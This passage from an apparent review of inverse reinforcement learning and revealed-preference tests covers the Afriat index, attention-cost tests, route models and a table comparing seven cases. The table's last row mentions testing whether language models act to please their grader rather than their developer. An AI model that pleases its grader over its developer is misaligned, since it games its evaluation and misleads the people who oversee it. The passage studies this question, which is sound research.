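Here φₖ is the worth of basket k, and λₖ is the worth of an extra dollar on that occasion. In the example, Tuesday's basket costs $1 less at Monday's prices, so φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −λ₁. Likewise, φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible. When the inequalities have solutions, a standard linear program finds them, and each solution gives a reward function that fits.

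The test depends on the assumption that more is better, because any purchase would be optimal for a customer who valued everything at zero. Prices must also vary in the right way. If only the budget changed, any set of purchases that used up the budget would pass the test.

A single slip counts as a violation, so researchers also measure how severe the violations are. One index is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with one another, which here is one half. The Afriat index is the fraction of each budget left after shrinking the budgets just enough to remove the contradictions. Here it is 0.8, as if the customer wasted up to a fifth of their money.

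The test can rule out every reward in its class, but passing it does not show that someone weighs up their options. A person who always spends half the budget on coffee and half on cake from habit will pass at any prices, because maximising a reward equal to the number of coffees times the number of cakes would lead to the same purchases.

Krishnamurthy also describes an extension to agents who need resources such as time or attention to get information. The observer knows the true state and the action but not what the agent noticed. To pass the test, the agent must be unable to gain by always replacing any one action with another, given what each action reveals about the state. It must also be unable to gain by swapping its attention strategies between environments.

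Suppose food is equally likely to be in the left or the right box, and a correct guess earns 1 drop of juice in one environment and 3 in another. An agent guesses correctly 80% of the time for 1 drop and 60% of the time for 3. It meets the first condition, since it picks the more likely box in both environments. Its expected earnings total 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6 drops. If it swapped its levels of attention, it would earn 0.6 + 2.4 = 3.0 drops for the same total effort, so no cost of attention makes this behaviour optimal.

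The observer needs at least two environments, because some cost of attention always fits the agent's behaviour in a single one. The agent's prior beliefs and cost of attention must be the same in all of them. The observer must also know something about the rewards, such as the sizes of the prizes here. In the conditions as Krishnamurthy prints them, the rewards are unknown, so setting every reward to zero satisfies the conditions whatever the agent does.

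Krishnamurthy's main application is radar. A drone's manoeuvres act as prices and the radar's use of its resources as purchases, so the drone's operators can test whether the radar is optimising anything. They can choose manoeuvres that make the test informative, as an experimenter chooses new environments. The mice, macaques and tennis players made sequences of decisions without price lists, so researchers can't apply the simple version of the test to them directly.

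### Two parameters or 360 million

When a class has few parameters, people can check what it implies. Rust could show Zurcher a curve based on two costs and ask whether it looked right. But such a class may be too simple, which distorts the estimates of the parameters it does include. Flexible classes avoid some of these errors but are harder to interpret.

The Google Maps model is at the far end of this range, with more than three parameters for every recorded trip. According to Rawat and Rust, the estimated preferences reflect trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. But nobody can inspect so many numbers one by one, and a good fit to the trips used to estimate them would be weak evidence that they are correct.

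The improvement in route quality is a more relevant result, because the model is meant to recommend routes. But it does not show that each part of the reward corresponds to something travellers want. A road may score badly because drivers dislike its hill, or because of a junction missing from the data. Both explanations lead to the same recommendations today, but the recommendations would differ if engineers rebuilt the junction.

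To recommend routes on an unchanged network, I would choose the model that best predicts new trips, however many parameters it has. To find out whether travellers mind hills, I would instead use a smaller model and compare routes that differ mainly in steepness. Researchers can also combine the two approaches by fitting a flexible model with a penalty for departing from a simple one. The departures that remain despite the penalty show what the simple model lacks.

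### The seven cases compared

Most of the tests in the seven cases compare one optimal agent with another, using behaviour from the same environment. The main exceptions are the test that changes language models' beliefs, the tracking test on a withheld condition, and the tennis study's comparison with a model that does not assume optimal choice.

| Case | What the observer assumed | What the observer inferred | Rivals compared | Main test |
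| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bus engines | Correct expectations about mileage, a fixed discount factor | Cost of replacement, rise in running costs | Forward-looking and myopic managers, several cost shapes | Likelihood ratio, then Zurcher's own opinion |
| Two food boxes | The structure of the task, rational choice given the agent's beliefs | Assumed food rates, costs, beliefs at each moment | No rival to the belief-based planner in the macaque studies | Recovery of simulated agents' parameters, activity in an artificial network |
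| Steering to a vanished target | Beliefs that follow a Kalman filter, known physics | Assumed speed and noise, cost of effort | None for the full method | Parameter recovery, differences between groups of people |
| Tracking and reaching | Linear dynamics and quadratic costs for tracking, eight candidate costs for reaching | Perceptual uncertainty, effort cost, weights on the costs | Four nested models of tracking, single and mixed costs of reaching | WAIC and a withheld condition for tracking, distance from measured paths for reaching |
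| Mice in a maze | Knowledge of the maze, softmax choice | Reward maps and when they change | Fixed, drifting, switching and history-dependent rewards | Held-out prediction, with dopamine as an outside check in another task |
| Tennis serves | Winning as the reward, correct planning | Beliefs about each serve's chances | Planning for the game, point or serve, and a description without optimal choice | AIC, equality of success rates |
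| Neural networks and language models | The form of the reward, or which parties' wishes matter | Reward weights, or the relative influence of grader and developer | Different reward functions, pleasing the grader or the developer | Recovery of a known training reward, behaviour after a change of beliefs |
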